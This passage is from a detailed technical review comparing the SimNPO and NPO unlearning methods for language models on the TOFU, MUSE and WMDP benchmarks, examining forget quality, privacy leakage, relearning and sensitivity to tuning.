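*RapidUn* (2025) weights both forget and retain examples, using estimates of each example's influence instead of its difficulty. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) suggests on theoretical grounds that the forget answer alone doesn't contain enough information to determine difficulty. It links difficulty to how sensitive the retrained model is to the retained data and to how strictly the unlearned model is compared with the retrained one, neither of which SimNPO's weight uses.

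Weighting by harm can leave the most entangled examples in place. Someone who asks a company to delete their data needs all of it removed, including the parts whose removal does the most harm. An unlearning method can therefore use harm to set its pace, but it still has to unlearn every example.

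## How much better is SimNPO on fictitious authors?

In Fan and colleagues' experiments on TOFU, SimNPO beats NPO on both forget quality and model utility. The difference in forget quality is equivalent to a few answers in several hundred, too few to rank the two methods. The difference in utility is clear only on the larger forget set. Other researchers have found SimNPO much better than NPO, about as good, or worse, depending on how they tuned the methods and which scores they combined.

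### The published scores

Fan and colleagues ran Forget05 and Forget10 on Llama-2-7B-chat. The Forget05 scores are averages over five runs. "Refusal training" teaches the model to answer the forget questions with some version of "I don't know".

| Model | FQ, Forget05 | MU, Forget05 | FQ, Forget10 | MU, Forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
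| GradDiff | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.54 |
| Refusal training | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.57 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

Only NPO and SimNPO come close to the retrained model on forget quality. On Forget05 their utility differs by 0.01, and Fan and colleagues don't report how much utility varied between runs. On Forget10 the difference is 0.07, and SimNPO ends with the same utility as the original model.

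Utility stayed at 0.62 under SimNPO even though the model got worse on questions about the retained authors. The overlap between its answers and the right ones fell from 0.98 to 0.54, and the probability of the right answer fell from 0.99 to 0.76. Higher scores on real authors and general facts offset these losses. For example, the probability score for real authors rose from 0.44 to 0.54.

SimNPO preserves knowledge of the retained authors better than NPO does, by a wide margin on Forget10 and a narrow one on Forget05, but both methods lower the model's scores on them. The harmonic mean of the three retained-author scores alone, calculated from the published table, is 0.73 for the original model on Forget10, 0.57 after SimNPO and 0.43 after NPO. On Forget05 it is 0.51 after SimNPO and 0.47 after NPO.

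### How many answers separate 0.79 from 0.99?

Forget quality is a p-value, which makes small differences look large. If D is the largest gap between the two models' truth-ratio distributions, with n answers from each model, the p-value is approximately

p ≈ 2 × (e^(−2t²) − e^(−8t²) + …), where t = D × √(n/2)

Forget05 has 200 questions, so a gap of 0.065 gives t = 0.65 and p = 0.79. Fan and colleagues don't report the gaps, so the ones in the table are calculated backwards from their scores, assuming that the test compared one truth ratio per question from each model.

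| Forget set | Method | FQ | Largest gap | In answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget05 | NPO | 0.79 | 0.065 | 13 of 200 |
| Forget05 | SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.044 | 9 of 200 |
| Forget10 | NPO | 0.29 | 0.069 | 28 of 400 |
| Forget10 | SimNPO | 0.45 | 0.061 | 24 of 400 |

By this calculation, the methods differ by about four answers on each forget set. The test would reject a match with the retrained model at a gap of about 28 answers on Forget05 and 39 on Forget10, so it doesn't reject a match for either method on either set.

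The calculation also explains most of NPO's fall from 0.79 to 0.29. Its gap barely changed, but the same gap gives a lower p-value when there are more answers. A gap of 0.065 gives a p-value of 0.79 with 200 answers and 0.37 with 400. So forget quality can't be compared across forget sets of different sizes.

Above the threshold, a higher p-value isn't good evidence of a better match. If two sets of truth ratios came independently from the same distribution, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a perfect method would score below 0.79 about four times in five. The two models answer the same questions, so their truth ratios aren't independent, and a perfect method would probably tend to score higher than this calculation implies. Even so, a p-value of 0.79 is no reason to think NPO failed.

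The published scores are p-values averaged over five runs, so converting a score into a single gap can hide differences between runs. NPO's 0.79 could mean a gap of 13 answers in every run, or 9 answers in three runs and 17 in the other two, which would average 0.78. If NPO varied that much between runs and SimNPO didn't, SimNPO would be more dependable, and that would be a better reason to prefer it than the averages. Fan and colleagues don't report the individual runs.

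Other groups found the opposite on Forget05 with Llama-2-7B, where NPO had higher forget quality than SimNPO in both the BalDRO and SatImp experiments.

Forget quality also depends only on truth ratios. On Forget05, the retrained model gives the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.15, compared with 0.06 after NPO and 0.03 after SimNPO. Fan and colleagues label this column as 1 minus the probability, but for the unlearned models it seems to hold the probability itself, since gradient ascent, which destroys the model, scores 0.00. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) reports the complements of nearly the same numbers. So SimNPO is closer than NPO to the retrained model on truth ratios but further from it on probability. Both methods make the answers less likely than they would be if the model had never trained on them.

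### What the models write

Fan and colleagues print answers to seven of the 200 questions in Forget05. Four of them show the range:

| Question | Original answer | Retrained model | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs of Hina Ameen's parents | Real estate agent and doctor | Journalist and school teacher | Research scientist and counselor, then a stray German word | Research scientist and counselor |
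| Award won by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti | Prix Goncourt | Golden Booker Prize | "Paws of Distinction", with a note that the award is fictitious | Sapphire Literary Award |
| Moshe Ben-David's upcoming books | No public information | Continuously working on new material | No details available | A next book called "Guardians of the Holy Ark" |
| Raven Marais's writing style | Descriptive yet concise | Rich and evocative | The word "running", over and over | The word "running", over and over |

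The retrained model gives fluent, made-up answers, and SimNPO usually does too. NPO is more likely to repeat itself or insert German words such as "Hinweis" (note). These errors make it easy to tell that someone has tampered with the model, though they don't reveal the forgotten fact.

Fan and colleagues count NPO's reply about Ben-David's books as a failure to forget because it means the same as the original answer. This is weak evidence, since a model with no information about him could reasonably give no details. A question about how old he was when he began writing has the same problem.

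Both methods fail on the question about Marais's writing style. Fan and colleagues also call this a failure to unlearn, but the reply contains nothing about Marais and looks more like collapse, the problem NPO was meant to fix. Seven hand-picked examples can't show how often either method fails this way.

### An outside ranking

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, put eight unlearning methods into one code base and compared them on Forget10 with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. None of them worked on SimNPO, though three helped create TOFU and two proposed AltPO, one of the competing methods. They allotted 27 tuning trials to each method and scored the winner in three areas:

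- **Forgetting** is the harmonic mean of four scores, each subtracted from 1: extraction strength, the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, the probability of a paraphrased answer, and a truth ratio.
- **Privacy** comes from four membership inference attacks, which guess from a model's confidence whether it trained on a given text. The attacks compare the forget examples with newly written fictitious authors. A method scores well if the attacks do about as well on its model as on the retrained one.
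- **Utility** combines model utility with a classifier's judgment of whether the answers are gibberish.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores. In an appendix, Dorna and colleagues also rank the methods without the privacy score. Two of the other methods are RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on text it should forget towards a random direction, and AltPO, which trains the model towards its own plausible wrong answers.

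| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall (rank) | Without privacy (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1) | 0.49 (6) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2) | 0.53 (5) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 (3) | 0.40 (7) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 (4–6) | 0.76 (2) |
| Refusal training, ordinary loss | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 (4–6) | 0.14 (8) |
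| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (4–6) | 0.69 (4) |
| Refusal training, DPO loss | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 (7) | 0.71 (3) |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8) | 0.87 (1) |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

SimNPO's lead over NPO comes entirely from its privacy score. If NPO had SimNPO's privacy score and kept its own other scores, its overall score would be 0.66 and it would rank first. If the privacy score is excluded, SimNPO drops from first to sixth, NPO rises to fourth, and GradDiff moves from last to first.

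The ranking with privacy is better for judging whether a model behaves as if it had never seen the data. The retrained model is the gold standard for this, but it scores only 0.31 on forgetting because it can guess parts of many answers. Without privacy, its overall score would be about 0.47, below six of the eight methods, so that ranking rewards forgetting too much. (The appendix table repeats 0.58, but the formula gives 0.47.) GradDiff's first place in the ranking without privacy is more reasonable if the goal is to remove as much as possible, as it might be for dangerous knowledge.

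NPO's privacy score of 0.06 is even lower than the original model's 0.10, probably because NPO forgot too much. Its forgetting score is well above the retrained model's, and unusually low confidence in certain texts reveals that a model was trained on them almost as clearly as unusually high confidence does.

The tuning rule may have caused this. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. They left out privacy because measuring it requires a retrained model, which a company wouldn't have. The rule favors settings that make a model forget more than the retrained model does, and the final ranking then penalizes that excess. NPO might have done much better with gentler settings. But a company would have to tune in a similar way, and SimNPO still ended up almost exactly at the retrained model's level of forgetting (0.32 against 0.31), which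 counts in its favor.

### How much depends on tuning

Batorski and Swoboda used a small language model to write new loss functions for unlearning, test them and refine the best. To compare SimNPO fairly with the resulting losses, they ran it on Forget10 with 48 combinations of settings, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the frozen model. The table gives the range of results at each learning rate.

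| Model | Extraction strength, forget set | Probability of forgotten answers | MU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| SimNPO, learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18–0.57 | 0.37–0.85 | 0.58–0.60 |
| SimNPO, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.10–0.37 | 0.09–0.74 | 0.59–0.60 |
| SimNPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.06–0.16 | 0.05–0.53 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Retrained | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

Depending on the settings, SimNPO forgets almost nothing or more than it should, while model utility hardly changes. Setting its temperature β to 3.5 or 4.5 made little difference. The learning rate mattered a great deal, as did two settings that Batorski and Swoboda describe as a switch for the retain loss and the weight on that loss.

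Those descriptions are probably wrong, because turning on the "switch" and raising the "weight" both increased forgetting, whereas a stronger retain loss would have reduced it. The values also match the grid that Dorna and colleagues used for SimNPO. In that grid, the parameter that is either 0 or 1 is the margin γ, so the other is probably the weight of the forget loss.

If so, Fan and colleagues' advice to leave the margin at 0 did not hold in these runs. None of the 24 runs with a margin of 0 brought the probability of the forgotten answers below 0.31, far above the retrained model's 0.12, whereas a margin of 1 could lower it to 0.05. Fan and colleagues found 0 best for Llama-2-7B on Forget05, but using a different model, a different forget set and LoRA training was enough to change which margin worked best.

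The choice of settings can also change which method scores higher. In Batorski and Swoboda's main comparison on Forget10, NPO has a utility of 0.57 and SimNPO 0.56. SimNPO's scores there match one of the five-epoch runs from the grid. With ten epochs and otherwise the same settings, SimNPO forgot just as much and had a utility of 0.58, higher than NPO's.

NPO left the forgotten answers at a probability of 0.29 in that comparison, so it forgot less than the retrained model. In Dorna and colleagues' runs, which used the same forget set and size of Llama, NPO forgot more than the retrained model. Whether NPO under-forgets or over-forgets on TOFU therefore seems to depend mostly on its tuning.

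Batorski and Swoboda also sampled loss functions from the language model without refining them. On Forget05, the best of up to 50 samples roughly matched the best published methods, including SimNPO. Some of the samples were nonsense, so the result is less a measure of the language model's skill than of how well one can score on TOFU by trying many losses and keeping the best.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, tested how much of each method's score comes from tuning. They gave each method seven tuning runs on Forget10, with six models. As a shortcut, they then trained only two unlearned models per method and searched for a good weighted average of their parameters and the original model's. The scores below combine forgetting and retention, and higher is better.

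| Model | NPO, tuned | SimNPO, tuned | NPO, averaged | SimNPO, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.72 | 6.89 | 7.08 | 7.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.19 | 7.11 | 7.29 | 7.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.62 | 7.12 | 6.82 | 7.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.46 | 6.21 | 6.58 | 6.84 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.77 | 6.70 | 6.73 | 7.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.83 | 7.04 | 7.05 | 7.17 |

SimNPO beats NPO on all six models with or without averaging the weights, which is the most consistent evidence for it on TOFU. But averaging shrinks its mean lead from 0.74 to 0.23, and on the two smallest Llama models the lead almost disappears. Most of the lead under ordinary tuning therefore came from NPO ending up further from its own best point. That difference still matters to anyone who has to tune the method, and SimNPO's seven runs also took 14% to 28% less computing time than NPO's.

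Yang and colleagues had a language model grade the answers to the forget questions for fluency, relevance, hallucination and correctness. After tuning, SimNPO got higher grades than NPO on five of the six models, losing only on Llama-3.2-3B. The token-weighted method WGA had a higher combined score than SimNPO on four models, but its grades were below 1 on five of the six, compared with 3.5 to 6.1 for SimNPO. SimNPO therefore keeps the model's answers readable, unlike some methods that forget more strongly.

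Two newer methods, LUNAR and BS-T, beat NPO and SimNPO on both the combined score and the grades for every model. LUNAR steers the model's activations on forget questions towards those it has when it doesn't know an answer. BS-T lowers the probabilities of the correct token and its most likely alternatives.

Yang and colleagues also report that good settings transfer poorly between models and datasets, and that the training loss is little help in finding them. The loss improves steadily while the quality of the unlearned model rises and then falls, so someone tuning SimNPO or NPO has to evaluate the model itself to know when to stop.

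### Relearning

An unlearned model may still hold information that a little more training can bring back. To test this, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned their Forget05 models on 40 answers, a fifth of the forget set, for up to three epochs and tracked forget quality. They used either the 40 shortest answers or a random 40, and repeated the random version five times.

SimNPO's forget quality stayed higher than NPO's and fell more slowly. The shortest answers reduced NPO's forget quality more than random ones did, while SimNPO was robust to both. Fan and colleagues take this as confirmation that NPO under-forgets short answers, a problem that SimNPO's division by length should correct. The result fits their account but doesn't show whether removing the reference model played any part.

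SimNPO's forget quality falls more slowly partly because SimNPO starts from a smaller gap, where the p-value is less sensitive. Suppose relearning widens the gap by five answers for both methods. NPO's gap goes from 13 to 18 and its forget quality drops from 0.79 to 0.39, while SimNPO's gap goes from 9 to 14 and its forget quality drops only from 0.99 to 0.71. Plotting the gaps themselves would show whether SimNPO resists relearning better or only starts from a smaller gap.

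The test also lacks a baseline. Any model learns something from 40 new answers, even one that never saw the forget set, but forget quality compares the relearned model with a retrained model that was not trained on those answers. Some of the drop is therefore due to ordinary learning.

Dorna and colleagues allowed for this in a study of the metrics. They fine-tuned a large collection of unlearned models on the whole forget set for one epoch and did the same to the retrained model. A metric scored 1 if it changed no faster in the unlearned models than in the retrained one. Their version of the truth ratio scored 0.43, so many unlearned models that seemed to have forgotten the material by that measure recovered it much faster than a model learning it for the first time. Extraction strength scored 0.68. Forget quality depends on truth ratios, so it probably overstates how much NPO and SimNPO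 have removed.

Other tests support the same conclusion, including Yin and colleagues' relearning from 20 forget examples. On their benchmark of planted personal data, Boglioni and colleagues found that current unlearning methods did well on the model's outputs but mostly missed the parameters that held the data, and that attacks could make the details resurface. The forgetting held up much better when they aimed a simple gradient-based method at those parameters. The weighting in NPO and SimNPO only sets how hard to push on each answer, not which parameters to target.

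## Does the advantage hold for news articles and books?

In Fan and colleagues' experiments on real text, SimNPO beats NPO by a wide margin on books and a narrower one on news. Length normalization can't explain either result, because the benchmark cuts its text into pieces of equal length. Much of the lead probably comes from tuning. Two other groups found that SimNPO made the model forget far too little of the news articles.

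### The MUSE benchmark

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built the *MUSE* test from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the articles, which date from after the model's release, and ICLM-7B on the books, which its pretraining data didn't include. The forget set has about 0.8 million tokens for News and 1.1 million for Books. The retain set is other BBC articles for News and pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki for Books. On Books, a good method should therefore remove the novels but keep general knowledge about them.

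The main scores, all on a scale of percentages, are:

- Verbatim memorization: the model gets the opening of a passage, and the score is the word overlap between its continuation and the real text.
- Knowledge memorization: the overlap between the model's answers and the right ones on questions that GPT-4 wrote from the text. The right answers are short phrases copied from the source, so a high score usually means the model knows the fact. Measured on the retain set, the same score shows how much knowledge the model has kept.
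- Privacy leakage: how well an attacker can tell that the model once trained on the forget set.

For privacy leakage, Lee and colleagues use an attack that tries to separate the forget set from similar text the model never saw. Its success is an AUC, a number between 0 and 1 for which 0.5 means guessing. The AUC is near 0 if the forget set looks like training data, and near 1 if the model finds it stranger than text it has never seen. The score compares this with the retrained model:

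privacy leakage = 100 × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model

A score of zero means the unlearned model matches the retrained one, a negative score means it forgot too little, and a positive score means it forgot too much. Lee and colleagues count only scores between −5 and 5 as a pass.

### News articles

Fan and colleagues published two sets of SimNPO scores for News. NPO's scores are the same in both versions of the paper.

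| Score on News | Original | Retrained | NPO | SimNPO, earlier version | SimNPO, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of forget set | 62.93 | 33.32 | 56.93 | 47.09 | 44.84 |
| Privacy leakage | −98.71 | 0 | 108.91 | 11.90 | 72.93 |
| Knowledge of retain set | 54.31 | 53.79 | 37.58 | 40.31 | 39.65 |

SimNPO is closer to the retrained model than NPO is on every row, in both versions. The clearest difference is in knowledge of the forget set. NPO almost stopped the model from reciting the articles, with a verbatim score of 2.53 compared with 20.75 for the retrained model, but the model could still answer most of the questions about them. On those questions, SimNPO closed about 60% of the gap to the retrained model, and NPO closed about 20%.

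SimNPO was not very selective, though. In the later version, it lowered the model's score by 29% on the forget set and 27% on the retain set. NPO was even less selective, lowering the score by 10% on the forget set and 31% on the retain set.

SimNPO's two-point lead on retained knowledge is too small to be meaningful. Lee and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for NPO on this score is 34.7 to 46.2. Their own run of NPO scored 40.5, slightly above both of SimNPO's scores.

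The privacy result changed most between versions. The retrained model's AUC on News is 0.47, so the earlier SimNPO score of 11.90 corresponds to an AUC of 0.53 and the later score of 72.93 to 0.81. An attacker would be nearly guessing at 0.53 and would do well at 0.81. SimNPO leaks less than NPO, whose AUC is 0.98, in both versions, but neither SimNPO score meets Lee and colleagues' threshold. The knowledge scores moved by only one or two points, so privacy leakage must be much more sensitive to the exact settings.

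### Harry Potter

| Score on Books | Original | Retrained | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorization | 99.56 | 14.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Knowledge of forget set | 58.32 | 28.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Privacy leakage | −56.32 | 0 | −31.17 | −19.82 |
| Knowledge of retain set | 67.01 | 74.50 | 23.71 | 48.27 |

NPO and SimNPO both removed everything the benchmark can detect, including what a model that never read the books can still get right. SimNPO kept twice as much of the knowledge it should retain as NPO did. Its lead of about 25 points is far larger than the margin of error, which is about 7 points either way for NPO.

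The later version's text gives SimNPO's privacy leakage on Books as −31.17. This looks like a slip, since the table lists −31.17 for NPO and −19.82 for SimNPO, and the earlier version's text also gives −19.82 for SimNPO.

The privacy scores on Books are also hard to interpret. Fan and colleagues read the negative values as a sign of forgetting too little, yet the SimNPO and NPO models both scored zero on recitation and on questions about the books. Gradient ascent without a retain loss destroyed the model and still scored −24.07. If the attacker can only guess on the destroyed model, its AUC there is 0.5, and the retrained model's AUC must be about 0.66. By that estimate, SimNPO's AUC is 0.53 and NPO's is 0.45. Both are close to chance, so the difference between SimNPO's −19.82 and NPO's −31.17 is weak evidence of which method forgot better.

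### Successive requests

In practice, deletion requests arrive one after another. Lee and colleagues simulated this by splitting a larger set of 3.3 million news tokens into four parts and unlearning them in turn. The models' retained knowledge tended to fall with each request. When Fan and colleagues repeated the test with SimNPO and NPO, SimNPO left less knowledge of the forget set and more of the retain set after the same number of requests. However, the test uses the same settings as the News comparison, so it has the same weaknesses.

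### Chunks of equal length

On TOFU, most of the initial variation in SimNPO's weights comes from dividing by answer length. Dividing by length can't cause any variation on MUSE if every training example has the same length.

The examples appear to be equally long. Lee and colleagues count every input as 2,048 tokens when they measure each method's speed. The *MUSE* instructions that accompany the SimNPO code set the same maximum and read the whole forget set from a single text file. They also show models saved 102 steps apart, with four inputs per device at each step. On one device, that makes 408 inputs per epoch, or about 836,000 tokens, which is the size of the News forget set.

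SimNPO's weight on a chunk is therefore

(1/2048) × 2σ(βm)

where m is the chunk's average log-probability per token. The factor 1/2048 is the same for every chunk, so it acts only like a larger λ and can't move effort from one chunk to another. Fan and colleagues' argument about short and long answers has no bearing here.

SimNPO can still weight chunks differently according to how well the model predicts them. On Books this hardly matters at the start, because the original model reproduces the novels almost perfectly. If it gives each token a probability of 0.95, and β is 0.75, the value the code's instructions give for Books, then SimNPO's weight 2σ(βm) is 0.98. The weight in NPO with length division would start at 1 and stay within about 2% of SimNPO's. So removing the reference model can't explain a 25-point lead on Books.

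On News, the original model knows the text less well, and it may have memorized some chunks better than others. If one chunk has an average log-probability of −0.5 and another −1, SimNPO at β = 0.7 gives them initial weights of 0.83 and 0.66, so the first gets about 25% more weight. At the β of 2.5 used in the earlier examples, the first would get almost three times the weight of the second. Averaging over 2,048 tokens also hides differences within a chunk, which can contain several articles.

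In principle, then, SimNPO's only remaining advantages on MUSE are a mild preference for better-known chunks and any gain from tuning β and λ. Tuning them could help NPO as much.

### Which NPO?

According to Dorna and colleagues, researchers have implemented NPO differently for TOFU and MUSE. Lee and colleagues give the usual formula for MUSE, with β = 0.1, so the difference must be in the code.

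Taken literally, the formula uses the log-probability of a whole chunk, which is a sum over 2,048 tokens. NPO's weight would then drop to one half once the average token had lost about 0.5% of its probability, and to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ once the average log-probability had fallen by 0.1. The optimizer can amplify small gradients, but not here, because the retain loss supplies a large one at every step. Forgetting would therefore stop almost immediately. But Lee and colleagues found that NPO reduced verbatim memorization on News from 58.4 to 1.2 and raised privacy leakage to 105.8.

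The code therefore probably compares the two models token by token, or averages over the chunk, instead of summing. On that scale β = 0.1 is very small. After the average log-probability has fallen by 5, NPO's weight would still be 0.76, while SimNPO's at β = 0.7 would be about 0.06. NPO would behave almost like gradient ascent (GA) for most of training, so it should forget too much.

Lee and colleagues' own scores support this reading. They ran GA and NPO with two retain losses. One was the ordinary training loss, which Fan and colleagues also used, and the other was a KL loss that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

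| Corpus and retain loss | Method | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge of forget set | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, KL | GA | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| News, KL | NPO | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| News, ordinary | GA | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| News, ordinary | NPO | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| Books, KL | GA | 16.0 | 21.9 | −40.2 | 37.2 |
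| Books, KL | NPO | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |
| Books, ordinary | GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | −26.5 | 10.7 |
| Books, ordinary | NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.8 | 22.8 |

With the KL loss on News, GA and NPO perform almost identically. NPO retains more than GA in the other three combinations of dataset and retain loss, so its weighting has some effect, but the choice of retain loss usually makes a bigger difference than the choice between GA and NPO.

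If this reading of the code is right, NPO on MUSE is close to the untested combination of a reference model and length division, but its β is about one-seventh of SimNPO's. A fair test of the reference model would use a higher β for NPO, in the same range as SimNPO's.

### Tuning and stopping

For SimNPO, Fan and colleagues searched over β, the retain coefficient λ and the margin γ. They trained for ten epochs, measured performance after each one and kept the best. In the instructions with their code, they use the eighth epoch for News and the tenth for Books. For NPO and the other methods, they used the benchmark's settings.

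Those settings include a stopping rule that puts NPO at a disadvantage on Books. Lee and colleagues stop training at the first epoch in which the model's retained knowledge falls below the retrained model's. On Books, the original model is already below that level before unlearning starts (66.9 against 74.5), so the rule would end training after one epoch. NPO with the ordinary retain loss ran for one epoch, while SimNPO ran for ten.

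More epochs would not necessarily hurt NPO. Each epoch also trains the model on fan-wiki text, which covers the same subject as the test text, though the benchmark keeps the two separate. Some of the knowledge SimNPO retained may have been lost early and then relearned through this training. Reporting both methods' scores after every epoch would show whether SimNPO's score dropped and recovered, and whether more epochs hurt NPO.

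The results on News are harder to reconcile with the rule. The original model scores only 0.2 points above the retrained one on retained knowledge, so almost any loss should end training. Yet the epoch selected for NPO is the tenth, where retained knowledge is well below the threshold.

The choice of retain loss matters on Books too. With the KL loss, NPO scored 17.0 on verbatim memorization and 25.0 on knowledge of the forget set, near the retrained model's 14.3 and 28.9, and 44.6 on the knowledge it should retain. SimNPO scored 48.27 on retained knowledge, which is within NPO's confidence interval of 36.5 to 52.8, but drove the other two scores to zero. Anyone who wants a model that behaves like the retrained one might well prefer this version of NPO, although its privacy leakage of −43.5 is worse. Fan and colleagues had good reason to use the same kind of retain loss for both methods,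 since that isolates the effect of the forget loss. But NPO's poor result on Books comes from pairing it with one particular retain loss, and doesn't show how well it can do with a better one.

### Results from other groups

The TPO and BalDRO experiments both gave SimNPO a privacy leakage score close to −100 on the MUSE news articles, about the score of a model that has forgotten nothing. Fan and colleagues reported 11.90 and 72.93. For NPO, however, the score in the TPO experiments almost exactly matched the one in Fan and colleagues' table.

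SimNPO's results on News range from hardly any forgetting to clear over-forgetting, depending on who ran it. Too large a retain coefficient could explain the runs with hardly any forgetting, since dividing by 2,048 makes the forget step very small compared with a retain loss that isn't divided in the same way. Fan and colleagues kept λ between 0.05 and 0.25. If this explanation is right, the method works on long text only within a narrow range of settings, and the retrained model needed to identify the right setting is not available in practice.

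The privacy score may not be a reliable guide to that setting either. In Dorna and colleagues' study of metrics on TOFU, the attack that MUSE uses scored 0.93 out of 1 for distinguishing models that had trained on the forget set from models that hadn't. But it scored only 0.48 for stability when they compressed the models' weights to 4 bits, tied for the lowest of the 12 metrics they tested. They also cite earlier work in which compression alone turned a good privacy leakage score into a bad one.

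Evidence from outside MUSE partly favors SimNPO on books. In the CALIBURN experiments, SimNPO removed far more of a model's Harry Potter knowledge than NPO did, but the model also lost more general knowledge. This is consistent with SimNPO unlearning long text more strongly than NPO does at its usual settings, but doesn't show that SimNPO forgets more selectively.

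## Does the advantage hold for hazardous knowledge and other facts learned in pretraining?

SimNPO's advantage over NPO holds only partly for knowledge learned in pretraining. When removing biosecurity knowledge, SimNPO preserves slightly more of the model's general ability than NPO, but both lose far more of it than a method that alters only a few layers. SimNPO does worse than NPO on obscure historical facts, forgetting less and damaging the model more. The two perform similarly on facts about famous people.

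### What changes when the knowledge comes from pretraining

On TOFU and MUSE, researchers can make a retrained model with little compute by repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set. For knowledge from pretraining, they would have to repeat the pretraining, so no retrained model exists. Without one, they can't compute forget quality or privacy leakage, so they measure accuracy on questions about the unwanted knowledge and on questions about everything else. They also have to guess how low accuracy on the unwanted knowledge should go, since nobody knows how well a model that had never read the material would do.

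TOFU uses the same questions for unlearning and testing. To remove hazardous knowledge, researchers instead train on documents about a field, then test with questions that those documents may not answer. The same facts also appear in many other places in the pretraining data.

### Biosecurity questions

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing gets about 25% right. Researchers usually report WMDP together with MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 academic and professional subjects.

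The WMDP paper also proposed RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the method that pushes activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. RMU trains the weights in only a few layers, and a second loss term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model.

Fan and colleagues compared the three methods on Zephyr-7B, a chat model, using plain biosecurity texts as the forget set and unrelated text as the retain set.

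| Model | Error rate on biosecurity questions | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Guessing | 0.75 | 0.25 |

NPO and SimNPO both reduce the model to guessing, and RMU comes fairly close, but the three methods differ greatly in how much general knowledge they remove. The original model scores 34 points above chance on MMLU. RMU lowers that score by 2 points, SimNPO by 11 and NPO by 15, so SimNPO removes about a third of the model's measurable general knowledge and NPO a little under half.

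SimNPO's four-point lead on MMLU comes at equal error rates on the forgotten material, which most comparisons of the two methods lack, but both models are at chance. A model can't do worse than chance unless it systematically avoids the right answers, so equal error rates don't show that unlearning went equally far. NPO may have lost more on MMLU because it continued further after reaching chance. Scores from earlier in training, when both models still scored above chance, would show which method loses less MMLU accuracy for the same forgetting.

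Fan and colleagues tested one model and one of WMDP's fields. They found no public implementation of NPO for this task, so they adapted their own TOFU code. For both methods, they searched the same range of β and fixed the retain coefficient at 5, although SimNPO divides its forget step by length and NPO doesn't. On TOFU, they had used quite different ranges for the two methods.

The SimNPO paper acknowledges that NPO and SimNPO both work by driving the model away from its starting point, which always reduces its utility somewhat, and that the loss is most evident when removing knowledge or a capability, as on WMDP. It attributes RMU's better MMLU score to RMU changing only layers 5, 6 and 7, while the other two methods change the whole model.

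### A second test on the same model

The CALIBURN experiments also used Zephyr-7B, but Yang and colleagues trained every method only in the layers that RMU uses, and they ran most methods without retain data. RMU scored 25.5% on MMLU without retain data, about what random guessing would score, and 57.2% with it. So training only a few layers can't be the whole reason that RMU preserves general knowledge, and the retain data must account for much of that effect.

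SimNPO scored nearly the same as in Fan and colleagues' run (27% on the biosecurity questions and 47% on MMLU), despite the narrower training and the missing retain data. NPO reduced the model to guessing in Fan and colleagues' run but barely lowered the biosecurity score in Yang and colleagues'.

The length of the texts may account for this. Yang and colleagues cut each text to 512 tokens and set NPO's β to 0.05. If their code sums the log-probabilities over the text, as NPO's formula does, the smoothing weight falls to one half once the average token has lost about 4% of its probability. NPO's updates would then shrink almost as soon as unlearning began. Whatever the cause, NPO's results on this benchmark vary widely between implementations, which weakens any claim about how far SimNPO beats it.

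Yang and colleagues also ran the cybersecurity questions and reported how the scores changed with more training. All numbers are percentages.

| Field | Method | Epochs | Hazardous questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Original | – | 63.7 | 58.1 |
| | SimNPO | 1 | 54.1 | 56.1 |
| | SimNPO | 2 | 27.1 | 47.4 |
| Cybersecurity | Original | – | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| | NPO | 1 | 40.1 | 56.8 |
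| | NPO | 3 | 36.9 | 55.3 |
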